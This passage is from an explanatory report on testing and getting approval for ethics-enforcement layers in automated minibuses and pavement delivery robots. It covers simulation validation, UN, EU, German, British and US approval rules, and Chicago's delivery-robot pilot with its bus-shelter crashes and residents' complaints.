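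It offers two alternatives. One divides the formation penalty by the injury penalty and lets the drone consider formation only when the ratio exceeds 0.4. The other combines the two penalties into a single number, so that similar situations mostly get similar numbers, and assigns a new penalty to each range of these numbers. When both original penalties are high, their ratio may still be low, so the first method can lightly penalise a situation that the second penalises heavily.

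The preprint has not been peer reviewed and reports no test of whether the method improves the drones' decisions. People also have to choose the penalties, and according to the preprint, the validity of the whole process depends on that choice.

The idea of tension is more useful to the delivery company than the scoring. The company could simulate every combination of 10 pavement widths, 10 positions for a man lying on the ground and 10 arrival times for a wheelchair user. The software would report any of these 1,000 scenarios in which every move open to the robot breaks at least one of the two rules. With the original wording of Rule 2, this search would have found the blocked kerb ramp without anyone having to think of it.

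Tang and colleagues use another approach that doesn't require a team to define the right behaviour in advance. They change one feature of a scenario, run it again and compare the results. If two scenarios differ only in a pedestrian's age or sex, for example, the car should drive the same way in both.

The method was tested on the driving software built into VTD, a commercial simulator, in scenarios where the car could not avoid a crash. When a woman was in front of the car and a girl was in the lane to the left, the car tended to hit the girl at speeds such as 100 km/h. In another scenario, it hit a pedestrian instead of a boar.

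These results are weaker than they seem. Tang and colleagues don't describe any run in which the woman and the girl swapped places, and a car that always swerves left around an obstacle would hit whoever was standing there. That would be a serious fault, but not a preference for adults. The boar scenario needs the same check.

The method suits everyday encounters better than crashes. The company could simulate the same meeting on a narrow pavement with a person using a manual wheelchair, a powered wheelchair and a mobility scooter, and compare how much room the robot leaves each time. It could then stage the same meetings on the track. If the robot leaves less room for one group, something is wrong, even if the company hasn't yet decided how much room is enough.

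### What makes a simulator credible

Karle and colleagues argue that virtual and real tests often disagree because they rely on different models of the vehicle. Their remedy is a digital twin, a virtual copy of EDGAR that reproduces how the van moves, what its sensors detect and how data travels through its network. The network matters because a simulator that delivers every camera image instantly will not reveal the kind of delay that kept EDGAR waiting at the stop line.

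A simulator may reproduce some aspects of the real world well and others poorly. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, cites separate studies on validating simulated radar, vehicle dynamics and the estimation of human poses. The company's Rule 2 depends heavily on pose estimation, since the robot has to distinguish someone lying down from someone crouching, but precise tyre behaviour hardly matters at walking pace.

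The company can test its simulator by using it to predict the results of the track trials before running them. For each staged encounter, it records the predicted distance at which the robot will recognise the wheelchair, how long the robot will take to stop and how much room it will leave. It then measures all three on the track. Close agreement is better evidence that the simulator is accurate than realistic graphics or a general impression that the robot drove similarly. Approval authorities may ask for such evidence before they accept simulated results.

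The behavior of simulated people is harder to validate, because volunteers on a track know they are in a trial. Karle and colleagues use recordings from real driving to improve their simulation and find new requirements, and the company could do the same with its shadow-mode logs. Those logs show how passers-by walk around a robot, but only when the robot follows the nominal planner.

### How far each system has got

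Two searches of arXiv preprints from 2024 onwards, run in October 2026, found no public-road pilot designed to evaluate an explicit ethics layer. The searches did not include news reports or company announcements, so such a pilot may exist. The rulebooks come closest, because nuTonomy reported using them in its cars. However, the company's published experiments on who should bear the harm were run in simulation.

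The table gives the furthest stage that each system's developers have reported in the work described here, starting with the least tested.

| System | What it enforces | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| Moral vectoring (*Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering*) | Trade-offs between a mission and harm to birds | Concept and simulator design, no test results |
| Ethical Decision Head (Mbrice and colleagues) | Norms learned from ratings | 40 written test scenarios; work in CARLA still to come |
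| Reason-based agent (Dargasz) | Learned duties | Simulation on a small grid |
| RoTRA (Collenette and colleagues) | UK Highway Code | Simple driving simulation |
| Reasons-based supervisor (Suryana and colleagues) | Reasons of the driver, cyclist and policymaker | One simulated scenario |
| Ethics-aware learning agent (*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*) | Lower risk to all road users | 75 scenarios from Waymo's recordings of real traffic |
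| Collective-risk planner (Tolksdorf and colleagues) | Risk from each road user's viewpoint | 683 simulated scenarios |
| Munich risk planner (Geisslinger and colleagues) | Fair distribution of risk | 2,000 simulated scenarios; road test announced in 2023 |
| Ethical governor (Arkin) | Laws of war and rules of engagement | Simulator |
| Ethical layer (Vanderelst and Winfield) | Asimov's laws as a stand-in | Humanoid robots in a laboratory |
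| SLEEC@run.time (De Sanctis and colleagues) | Written rules with hedge clauses | Demonstration of one rule on a humanoid robot |
| Trajectory repair (Lin and colleagues) | Traffic rules, not ethics | One rule on a research van |
| Lab2Car (Heim and colleagues) | Collision and comfort limits, not ethics | 641.3 metres in public with a safety driver |
| Rulebooks (Censi and colleagues) | Ranked driving rules | Production code for self-driving cars, by the company's own account |

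## Legal approval for road vehicles

A team needs legal permission before it tests an automated vehicle on a public road. Most countries have separate rules for trials, in which someone is usually ready to take over, and for approval to sell or run driverless vehicles. A pilot of ethics enforcement will normally start under the trial rules, which are national or local. The approval rules still matter because they show what an authority will ask for later, and a few set binding requirements for how an automated vehicle must treat human life.

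Suppose a bus company wants to try five automated minibuses on one route. Its enforcement layer makes a minibus leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres when overtaking, and lets it cross a solid centre line to do so if the opposite lane is clear. The company expects to adjust the rule during the pilot. (Delivery robots that use pavements come under separate rules.)

### The two UN instruments

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules apply well beyond Europe, adopted the first worldwide rules on automated driving systems in two regulations. UN Regulation No. 185 is for members of a 1958 treaty, who recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States, and takes effect in each country only through national law.

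The UN Regulation and the GTR share a technical foundation. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both cover systems that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain, including those that hand control back to a driver on request. Neither covers driver aids such as adaptive cruise control. The UN Regulation applies to categories M1–M3 (passenger vehicles), N1–N3 (goods vehicles), and L6 and L7 (small four-wheelers called quadricycles), according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation. It therefore covers the minibuses, which are passenger vehicles.

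On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft UN Regulation on driverless vehicles. It becomes binding six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which is too early for the UN Regulation.

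Gardner (2026), in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, and UN News describe the main duties. For an applicant they amount to these steps:

1. The manufacturer sets up a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the system's life, and submits it to an audit.
2. It tests the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and shows that the test environments, including the simulators, are credible.
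3. It fits the vehicles with a device that stores safety-relevant data.
4. It presents a safety case to the approval authority, showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
5. Once the vehicles are in service, it monitors them and reports safety incidents and failures.

An enforcement layer is part of the driving system, so every approval step applies to it too. A university group that supplies only the layer would probably have to work through the vehicle's manufacturer. Britain has begun to consider whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle, according to documents on GlobalAutoRegs. It expects that the requirements would be hard to divide up, that suppliers would withhold information, and that it would be unclear who is legally responsible. Approving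 one layer separately from the rest of the driving system would make all these problems worse.

Neither Gardner nor UN News mentions a UN rule on how to distribute unavoidable harm, or on what a vehicle should do when two duties conflict. The company should check the adopted wording on both points before assuming that UN approval would endorse its cyclist rule. The official guidance is unlikely to fill a gap, because the draft described in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) offers explanations and examples but adds no obligations. The draft is also unfinished, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest adoption date.

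### The competent and careful driver

The UN rules, the EU regulation and British law all measure an automated vehicle against a competent and careful human driver. This standard is stricter than average human driving, which includes driving by people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

The standard does not specify how to determine what such a driver would do. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes that each manufacturer explain its own method and allow for national differences. The manufacturer can model a reference driver, describe the behaviour expected of one, or combine the two, and the authority should not presume that any of these approaches is better than the others.

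UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, uses a reference driver who takes 0.75 seconds to start braking after recognising a risk and then brakes at up to 0.774 g. If this model driver could have avoided a crash with a vehicle cutting in, the automated system should avoid it too.

A model like this is useful for collisions, but the bus company can't use it to decide how much room to leave a cyclist. For that, the company would do better to study how experienced bus drivers behave. It could film them on the same route, measure the gap and the speed at which they pass cyclists, and argue that its own rule is at least as considerate. The weakness of this approach is that careful drivers disagree about whether to cross the solid line to give a cyclist more room or to wait, and the standard doesn't specify which the minibus should do.

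### The EU regulation and its four ethical clauses

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that work within a predefined area, vehicles that run a predefined route between fixed points, and automated valet parking.

The applicant first submits an information document that describes the operational design domain, the safety concept, the acceptance criteria and the test scenarios, and reports the results with their uncertainty. The applicant also declares that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks, supplies an operating manual, and shows that the system meets UN rules on cyber security and software updates. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, then assesses the system. Member states keep the right to regulate an approved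 vehicle's operation in traffic, so the bus company would also need national or local permission for its route.

Annex II of the 2022 text contains the ethical requirements:

| Point | What the system must do | What this means for a planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.2(d) | Give the highest priority to protecting human life | Comfort, progress and property come lower |
| 2.1.1.1 | Apply no weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to one life or another is unavoidable | No factor for age or sex in such a choice |
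| 2.1.1.2 | Not subordinate lives outside the vehicle to lives inside it | It can't protect its passengers at everyone else's expense |
| 2.1.2 | Take account of road users' vulnerability when avoiding or softening a collision ("should", not "shall") | It may allow for a cyclist's lack of protection |

The Munich risk planner fits these clauses fairly well. Its harm formula ignores age and sex but scores a cyclist higher than a driver. The selfish planner that the Munich team used for comparison would have trouble meeting the clause on lives outside the vehicle. The Munich planner's responsibility term, which discounts the risk to a pedestrian who crosses on red, is harder to judge. Crossing on red is conduct, not a personal characteristic, but an inspector might object that the term gives the pedestrian's life less weight.

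The ban on weighting by personal characteristics can also conflict with the clause on vulnerability, since using a wheelchair is arguably both a personal characteristic and a vulnerability. A planner can reduce the conflict by estimating how badly a collision would injure each person, without giving anyone extra weight for who they are. The conflict rarely arises in ordinary driving because this ban, like the German Ethics Commission's, covers only unavoidable harm.

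An automated vehicle can pass the regulation's general test for risk even if it makes one group of road users less safe. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an *overall* level of risk, to occupants and other road users together, that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. Suppose human-driven buses on a route cause 10 serious injuries over some period, 6 to passengers and 4 to cyclists, and automated buses cause 7, 2 to passengers and 5 to cyclists. The automated buses pass because the overall risk has fallen, although cyclists are worse off. The clause on vulnerability is the best argument against accepting this, but it is phrased as advice and concerns emergencies.

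An amendment took effect on 24 March 2026, so applicants should use the consolidated text of that date. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) explains that the amendment adds provisions for automated valet parking and makes large-series production of such systems possible. The five minibuses would more likely use the small-series scheme, which limits how many vehicles of a type an applicant can register.

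The EU's AI Act exempts vehicles that need type approval from most of its duties. Instead, it obliges the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as human oversight and data quality, into account in future vehicle legislation. The bus company would therefore deal with the vehicle authority and would not normally need a separate AI Act assessment for its enforcement layer.

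### Germany's statute

Germany put a similar rule into its Road Traffic Act in 2021, a year before the EU regulation. An autonomous vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system has to choose between harms, it must put human life first. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, it may not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

The statute forbids one kind of reasoning but doesn't specify what the vehicle should do. It also doesn't settle whether a vehicle may count people and endanger one to spare three. A planner that minimises total risk does this, so its makers should ask the authority early whether that is allowed.

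An operator needs an operating permit for the vehicle from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, approval of the operating area from the authority responsible under state law, and registration. It must also appoint a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve certain manoeuvres. The Federal Motor Transport Authority also issues a separate testing permit for vehicles still under development, which the minibus pilot would probably need.

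### Great Britain and risk to particular groups

A trial in Great Britain needs no special permit if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured, and a driver or operator, on board or elsewhere, is ready and able to take control. The government's code of practice for trials, which is guidance, not law, asks organisers to write a safety case, publish a version of it, and talk to road authorities and the emergency services. The bus company could start this way, with a safety driver in each minibus.

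A service with no driver needs further approval, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created a permit for automated passenger services. In 2025 the government said that it would bring pilots forward to spring 2026. When deciding on an application, the authority must consider how far the service would improve understanding of what older and disabled passengers need. The permit holder must then publish reports on what it has done for these passengers. The minibus company would not have to report on its treatment of cyclists.

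The Act requires authorisation for wider deployment. A vehicle must be able to travel "safely" and "legally", and the Act defines "legally" as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator oversees driverless journeys. Giving the authorities false safety information, or withholding safety information from them, can be a criminal offence.

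The meaning of "safely" will depend on a Statement of Safety Principles, which the Department for Transport published in draft in June 2026. The draft's ten principles are based on observable driving behaviour rather than numerical targets. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, supports that choice in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*.

Under the sixth principle, automated vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group. This addresses the gap in the EU's definition of unreasonable risk, because an improvement for passengers would no longer excuse a large enough increase in danger to cyclists. The principle also concerns what happens to people, whereas the European bans on weighting by personal characteristics cover only what the software takes into account. Tang and colleagues cite research in which perception software missed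 children more often than adults. That software could satisfy the bans because it never used anyone's age to decide whom to protect, but it could still breach the sixth principle if the missed detections led to more danger for children.

Without a numerical target, though, an applicant can't know in advance how large an increase would be disproportionate. Crashes in a pilot of five minibuses would be far too rare to show a difference between groups. The company would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how early the software detects people in each group and how much room it leaves them.

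The principles are not yet law. The Department was due to analyse the consultation responses in October 2026, and Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. techUK expects the remaining consultation on the wider framework around the turn of the year and has asked for the principles to be applied flexibly. An applicant can design for the sixth principle now, but its wording may change.

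### The United States

The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. A vehicle that can't meet a standard, for example because it lacks conventional controls, needs an exemption. Once vehicles are on the market, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate them and order recalls. Since 2021, it has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems.

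NHTSA's guidance on automated driving systems is voluntary and under revision. The agency began the revision on 31 July 2026 and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 potential chapters, on topics including safety cases, remote assistance, accessible design and compliance with the laws of different jurisdictions, but none is about ethics. NHTSA's 2016 policy had a section on ethical considerations, which gave the example of a vehicle that can pass a double-parked car only by crossing a double yellow line. NHTSA wanted developers to resolve such conflicts openly, with input from regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users. It dropped the section from the guidance that replaced the policy in 2017.

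American support for the Global Technical Regulation doesn't make its safety case compulsory. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start incorporating all or part of such a regulation into national law, but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, as introduced in the House, would create a federal duty to prepare a safety case if Congress passes it, so applicants should check the bill's progress.

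States grant permission to use the road, and their rules vary. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that carries passengers there also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission. The bus company would apply for a permit to test with a safety driver, train its safety drivers and prove that it can pay for any damage. Its cyclist rule would have to comply with California's traffic law but would not need approval as an ethical rule.

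### When protecting someone breaks a traffic rule

The minibus's rule is most likely to cause legal trouble where it permits crossing a solid line. One clause of the EU regulation requires a system to comply with the traffic rules of the country it drives in, with no exception for good motives. Another gives the highest priority to protecting human life. The two are easier to reconcile in an emergency, because under the regulation the vehicle should brake or steer around people to avoid a collision. Overtaking a slow cyclist is not an emergency, since the minibus can stay behind her.

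The company should first look for an exception in traffic law itself. In Britain, the Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white centre line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less, if the road is clear. The company can write that condition into its rule:

> When overtaking a cyclist, the minibus must leave at least 1.5 metres. If this would mean crossing a solid line, it must stay behind the cyclist unless the cyclist is travelling at 10 mph or less and the opposite lane is clear for the whole manoeuvre.

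Where the law has no exception, a person may be able to authorise the manoeuvre. Under German law, a vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must enter a minimal-risk state. It then proposes manoeuvres to the technical supervisor, who decides whether to release one. Similarly, the EU regulation lets a remote operator confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary. This works when a parked lorry blocks the lane, but it is much less useful behind a moving cyclist, because the minibus would have to stop in the road and the cyclist would be gone before anyone made a decision.

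Britain's definition of "legally" accepts a low risk of infractions. But the company could hardly claim a low risk for a vehicle programmed to cross the line behind every cyclist riding at 12 mph, since the vehicle would commit the infraction each time.

For a first pilot, the company should therefore let the minibuses cross into the opposite lane only where this is legal. Each minibus can log every time the enforcement layer would otherwise have sent it across, how long it waited behind the cyclist, and whether the opposite lane was clear. If the logs show that waiting regularly makes things worse for cyclists, the company will have evidence for an exemption or a change in the law.

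### Changing the rules after approval

The SLEEC@run.time software lets an administrator replace a robot's rules while the robot is working. On an approved road vehicle, this feature could change something the authority had assessed. Reducing the minibus's passing distance from 1.5 metres to 1.2 would take a few seconds but would affect the risk to every cyclist on the route.

The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to identify the software relevant to approval, and the vehicle's log must record which version was running at each event. UN Regulation No. 156 covers the update process and requires the manufacturer to assess whether a change affects the approval. If the change does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before installing the update.

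Some governments want to make changes easier, at least for AI models. GlobalAutoRegs has a Dutch proposal from October 2026 for an audited "AI management system" that would control a company's data, testing and updates. The authority would oversee the company's procedures, so the company would not need a new approval for each updated model. This makes sense for an update that helps a camera recognise bicycles in the rain, but is less convincing for a change to the ranking of rules, which may shift danger from one group of people to another without affecting any safety test.

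The company could agree on limits with the authority beforehand. For example, it could show that the minibus is safe with any passing distance from 1.5 to 2 metres, and ask for permission to adjust the distance within that range. Adding an exception or changing the order of two rules would need a fresh review. The company should also avoid changing a rule during a measurement period, or it won't know which version produced the result.

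Learned driving systems are harder to review. Japan has pointed out that it is difficult to see how "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, decide what to do, or to reproduce what they did. A separate enforcement layer would give an inspector some written rules to read, but retraining the underlying model can change how often it triggers those rules, even when nobody has edited them.

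### What a vehicle has to record

The EU regulation lists 17 kinds of event that a driving system must record. They include the start of an emergency manoeuvre, a collision, a system failure and a request to a remote operator. Each record gives the type of event, the reason for it where appropriate, the date, time and position, and the software version.

The list does not include ethical interventions. The enforcement layer can make a minibus wait behind a cyclist without any listed event occurring. Even if the minibus deliberately crosses a line to give her room, it has to keep a record of the crossing only if an emergency manoeuvre, a collision, an aborted lane change or a crash-recorder trigger follows within 30 seconds. The legal log would therefore omit most of the occasions when the rule worked, as well as cases in which the software never recognised the cyclist and the minibus passed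 too close without touching her.

The recorded times are also coarse. The regulation requires whole seconds, accurate to within one second. That is enough to reconstruct the order of events in many crashes, but not to show whether the minibus started to move out half a second too late.

The company needs its own log in addition to the one the law requires. It should record, for each encounter, what the sensors detected, which rule applied, what the nominal planner proposed and what the enforcement layer did. A log this detailed can identify people and places, so data protection law will limit what the company can keep and for how long.

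### No accepted test of ethical behaviour

An approval authority can check some ethical requirements by examining the design. For example, if a vehicle's planner uses people's age as a factor, an inspector can find this and refuse approval. Showing that a vehicle treats people fairly on the road is much harder, and none of these regimes has an agreed test for it.

This is partly because the new rules rely less on fixed tests of any kind. A Japanese official who helped lead the work told UNECE's vehicle forum that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. This lets a company argue for an unusual mechanism, but two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same cyclist rule, and neither would have a standard test result to check its conclusion against.

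In a September 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain pointed out that UN Regulation No. 185 also contains some requirements with no specific provision for assessing them, and some assessments with no matching requirement. UNECE's experts have started a second phase of work that could correct this.

The measures under discussion mostly concern crashes. The European Commission presented research to the same group on warning signs that regulators could monitor. The research used American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. Such indicators can show that a minibus is driving dangerously, but not that it is driving considerately or that it leaves some cyclists less room than others.

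Targets for overall safety don't help a pilot much either. A footnote in the EU regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion. Five minibuses running 12 hours a day would take more than 450 years to reach that total.

The company will have to propose its own test and ask the authority to accept it before the pilot begins. For the ban on personal characteristics, it could stage an emergency on a track with an adult dummy and a child dummy, then swap their positions and repeat the runs. If the minibus's path depends on which dummy stands where, the company has to explain why. For the cyclist rule, it could set the number of staged overtakes, the speeds and the smallest acceptable gap in advance, and measure each gap with equipment independent of the minibus's sensors.

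## Permission for delivery robots and drones

A delivery robot that stays on the pavement usually needs no vehicle approval. EU law defines a motor vehicle as one designed to exceed 25 km/h, and US federal safety standards cover vehicles built mainly for public roads. A robot that travels along pavements at 5 mph (8 km/h) is outside both definitions, so permission depends on whoever controls the pavement.

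In the United States, more than 20 states have passed laws on "personal delivery devices", starting with Virginia in 2017. These laws typically limit the robots' speed and weight and often require insurance. Florida, for example, requires at least $100,000 of liability cover for a company's whole fleet. Some states also restrict what cities may forbid. Where the division of powers is unclear, robots may arrive before anyone has approved them. Ardy Kassakhian, a councillor in Glendale, California, complains in MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* that nobody asked the city's permission, and councillors at first didn't know which company owned the robots.

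British law is unsettled on whether delivery robots may use footways. The Highway Act 1835 makes it an offence to drive a carriage on a footway but doesn't specify whether a small robot is a carriage. Starship Technologies runs robots in several British cities despite this uncertainty. A company planning a British pilot should get written agreement from the local council. It should also get its own legal advice, because a council can't waive an Act of Parliament.

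ISO 4448, an international standard for robots in public spaces, so far offers applicants limited help. Its first part, published in 2024, is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements for robots.

### What permits ask for

DDOT, the transport department of Washington DC, sets conditions much like those in many state laws. A robot may not exceed 10 mph or weigh more than 90 pounds (41 kg) without its cargo. It must keep to pavements, crossings and alleys, be visible from 300 feet, and always give way to pedestrians. The operator must have a procedure for breakdowns, including how to remove the robot quickly, and display its contact details on each robot.

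Of these conditions, only the duty to give way concerns courtesy, and it is as vague as the Highway Code's "considerate". A company could claim that its robot had given way even if the robot had stopped on a kerb ramp. But the duty applies on every pavement, whereas the invented delivery company's Rule 1 applies only on narrow pavements and at ramps, so the company would need a broader rule in Washington.

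San Francisco is much stricter. San Francisco Public Works allows no more than nine test robots citywide, and a human operator must stay within 30 feet of each one. Testing must take place in districts zoned for production and repair, away from the streets with the most serious injuries. The company could not bring all 20 of its robots, and it might not learn much from the few it could bring, since they would probably meet few wheelchair users in an industrial district.

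Los Angeles makes operators renew their permits every year, and LADOT, its transport department, reserves the right to change the terms. This lets a city correct its mistakes. A company running a pilot there should ask for advance notice of any change.

### How Chicago set up its pilot

Chicago's City Council approved a two-year pilot of delivery robots on 21 September 2022, WTTW's *The Robots Are Coming* (2022) reported. The pilot used the "emerging business permit", which is for businesses that don't fit an existing licence. City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* explains that these permits last two years and can't be renewed, and that officials write the detailed terms. The transport department promised to assess whether robots could work "safely and effectively without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". The announcement did not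 define inconvenience or propose a way to measure it.

Two Los Angeles companies take part. Coco Robotics got its licence in November 2024 and Serve Robotics launched in September 2025. According to WBEZ's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026), a person always monitors each Coco robot remotely, while Serve's robots largely drive themselves and call on people when necessary. Together, the two fleets had about 100 robots by May 2026. The pilot is still growing, though it ends in May 2027 unless the council acts. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026) reported in December 2026 that Serve had started deliveries in three more neighbourhoods, with over 48,000 residents.

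### Two broken bus shelters

On 22 March 2026 a Serve robot drove through the glass side of a bus shelter, and two days later a Coco robot did the same at another shelter. Nobody was hurt. Both companies explained the crashes in *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), a newspaper article reposted by the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors meant to back one another up had failed at once. The company then changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters.

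Coco blamed the crash on dull light, which made the bus shelter's glass hard to detect, and on a remote operator who chose to go through the shelter to get around a post. It gave its operators more training and told them never to take a robot through a shelter. Coco said its robots had covered more than a million miles without another such crash. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* reports that Coco agreed to pay for the repair.

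Ethical rules would not have prevented the first crash, because the robot didn't detect the glass. The second crash is more instructive for a pilot of ethics enforcement, because a layer that checks only the nominal planner's proposals would not have checked the operator's command. The delivery company should therefore decide whether its rules also apply to remote operators and, if they do, when an operator may override them.

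### What residents objected to

Public opposition began well before the crashes. In CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*, North Side resident Josh Robertson said he had liked the idea of the robots until one came towards his family and they instinctively got out of its way. He petitioned the city to pause the pilot until it had published its findings on safety and disability access, held a public hearing and set clear rules. The petition had about 800 signatures in November 2025 and later reached about 4,400.

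The most common complaint is that the robots get in people's way. People who use wheelchairs, walkers and crutches have reported problems, and one man needed stitches after he stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on its safety flag. In September 2026, ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* showed a runner's video of several Coco robots blocking a sidewalk. Other residents are happy with the robots. In CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority of Lakeview East*, one woman said that they stop for people, move out of the way and cross with the lights.

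In early 2026 both companies asked to cover the whole of the 1st Ward. Its alderman, Daniel La Spata, invited residents to comment, and 83.7% of more than 750 respondents strongly disagreed with the plan. People who dislike robots were probably more likely to answer, so the survey doesn't measure the share of all residents who object. La Spata refused the expansion, which some headlines called a ban, but Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry* quotes him as saying that Coco would keep the part of the ward it already served.

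Privacy has since become the subject of legal disputes. La Nación's *Delivery Robots Accused Of Scanning Customers’ Faces, Sharing Biometric Data* describes two lawsuits filed on 9 October 2026, in which customers claim the robots measured their faces and hands without the written consent that Illinois law requires. Both companies deny collecting biometric data. The privacy risk is greater in an ethics pilot than in an ordinary delivery service, because a robot that gives way to wheelchair users has to recognise them, and its log then shows where and when it encountered a disabled person.

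### What the Chicago pilot can't answer

The companies must report injuries, and the city says it reviews monthly reports from both. In December 2025 the city also added a complaints category to its 311 helpline. In March 2026 Robertson was still asking the city to release data on safety and accessibility.

Publishing everything would still leave gaps. If a wheelchair user sees a robot on a narrow pavement and turns back, nobody is injured and the robot may not record the event. Complaints show that a problem exists but not how common it is. No Sidewalk Bots' *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (2025) reports that more than 900 people had filled in the incident field on the petition's website by February 2026, but some of them used it to express worries about surveillance. The number of encounters with robots behind the other responses is unknown, and could be ten thousand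 or several million.

The table sets out four questions that the city could have planned for before the first robot arrived.

| Question | What an answer needs | What Chicago has |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a robot make a wheelchair user turn back or go into the road? | A count of all such meetings, including the uneventful ones | Complaints and injury reports |
| Who gives way on a narrow pavement? | A definition of giving way, and observers or video | The companies' assurance that robots slow down near pedestrians |
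| Are pavements harder to use than before? | A survey of the same streets before November 2024 | A complaints category opened a year after Coco got its licence |
| Are remotely monitored robots more considerate than self-driving ones? | Both kinds on the same streets at the same times | Two fleets that started ten months apart in different areas |

Robertson's family raised the second question. They avoided a collision by moving, so a safety report would count the encounter as a success for the robot.

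The city could have planned better under this permit by telling operators in advance what to record. Chicago used the same type of permit for a 2019 trial of shared electric scooters, and the published terms included data-sharing standards and requirements to serve people without smartphones, according to Urbanism Next's *City of Chicago Requirements for Scooter Sharing Emerging Business Permit Pilot Program*. The scooter data would not have measured courtesy either.

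### Toronto and Glendale

Toronto banned delivery robots from pavements and cycle lanes in 2021, after its accessibility advisory committee warned of the hazard to people with limited mobility or sight. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user at the University of Pittsburgh, had already reported that a delivery robot stopped on the kerb ramp she needed and left her stuck in the road. The university paused the robots' trial. Disability advocates argue that a pilot on public pavements makes disabled people test subjects without their consent, and that disabled people have the most to lose if it goes badly.

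The operators argue that a ban also has drawbacks. Kashani says that every robot trip replaces a car trip, and cars are far more dangerous than robots. He overstates the effect, because some of those orders would have gone by bicycle or never been placed, but even a partial shift away from cars could make streets safer. Coco says it sends warnings about pavement hazards to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. Toronto's ban prevents the city from finding out whether benefits like these outweigh the obstruction.

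Butcher reports in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras* that Glendale's council approved a one-year pilot in September 2026 with two operators and up to 30 robots each. The operators must first agree on rules with the city, which can cancel the agreements on 30 days' notice. One councillor who supported the pilot wanted companies to respond faster to broken-down robots. Kassakhian, by then mayor, voted against the pilot. He had earlier described a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person and called for accessibility standards and limits in crowded areas.

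Glendale's approach is the best of the three for a pilot, provided the city uses the agreements to specify what operators must measure. A city without the staff to check the results would have good reason to follow Toronto's approach.

### What the delivery company would file

Requirements vary, but the company could use one set of documents for most authorities:

1. A map of the routes. San Francisco Public Works' *Application for Revocable Temporary Occupancy Permit* (2025) asks for the width of every pavement and crossing. The company needs these widths for Rule 1 anyway, and should add the kerb ramps.
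2. A description of the fleet, with the number of robots, their weight and top speed, and their days and hours of operation.
3. A supervision plan. For a trial of robots that collect food waste, the City of Detroit (2024) planned to have people follow the robots on foot, with one remote operator for each robot in difficult situations. The company should also state what has to happen before its attendants leave.
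4. A breakdown plan that gives a deadline for moving a stuck robot, with a shorter one if it is blocking a ramp.
5. Proof of insurance.
6. A privacy plan covering the cameras and the enforcement log. Detroit's plan deletes participants' phone numbers and pickup addresses every month.
7. The two ethical rules in full, a record of who was consulted about them, and the result that would count as failure.

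Few authorities will ask for the last item, the definition of failure. The company should file it anyway, because a published definition is hard to change quietly after the results are known.

The company should also check its rules against the permit. For example, Rule 1 can require a robot to back up, but Washington's terms would not let it use the road to do so. A robot waiting for release under Rule 2 could be in the way of an ambulance crew. The petition's organisers say they have received reports of robots interfering with emergency vehicles. The company could add an exception that moves the robot aside when a crew arrives, and it could tell the local ambulance service how to reach an operator.

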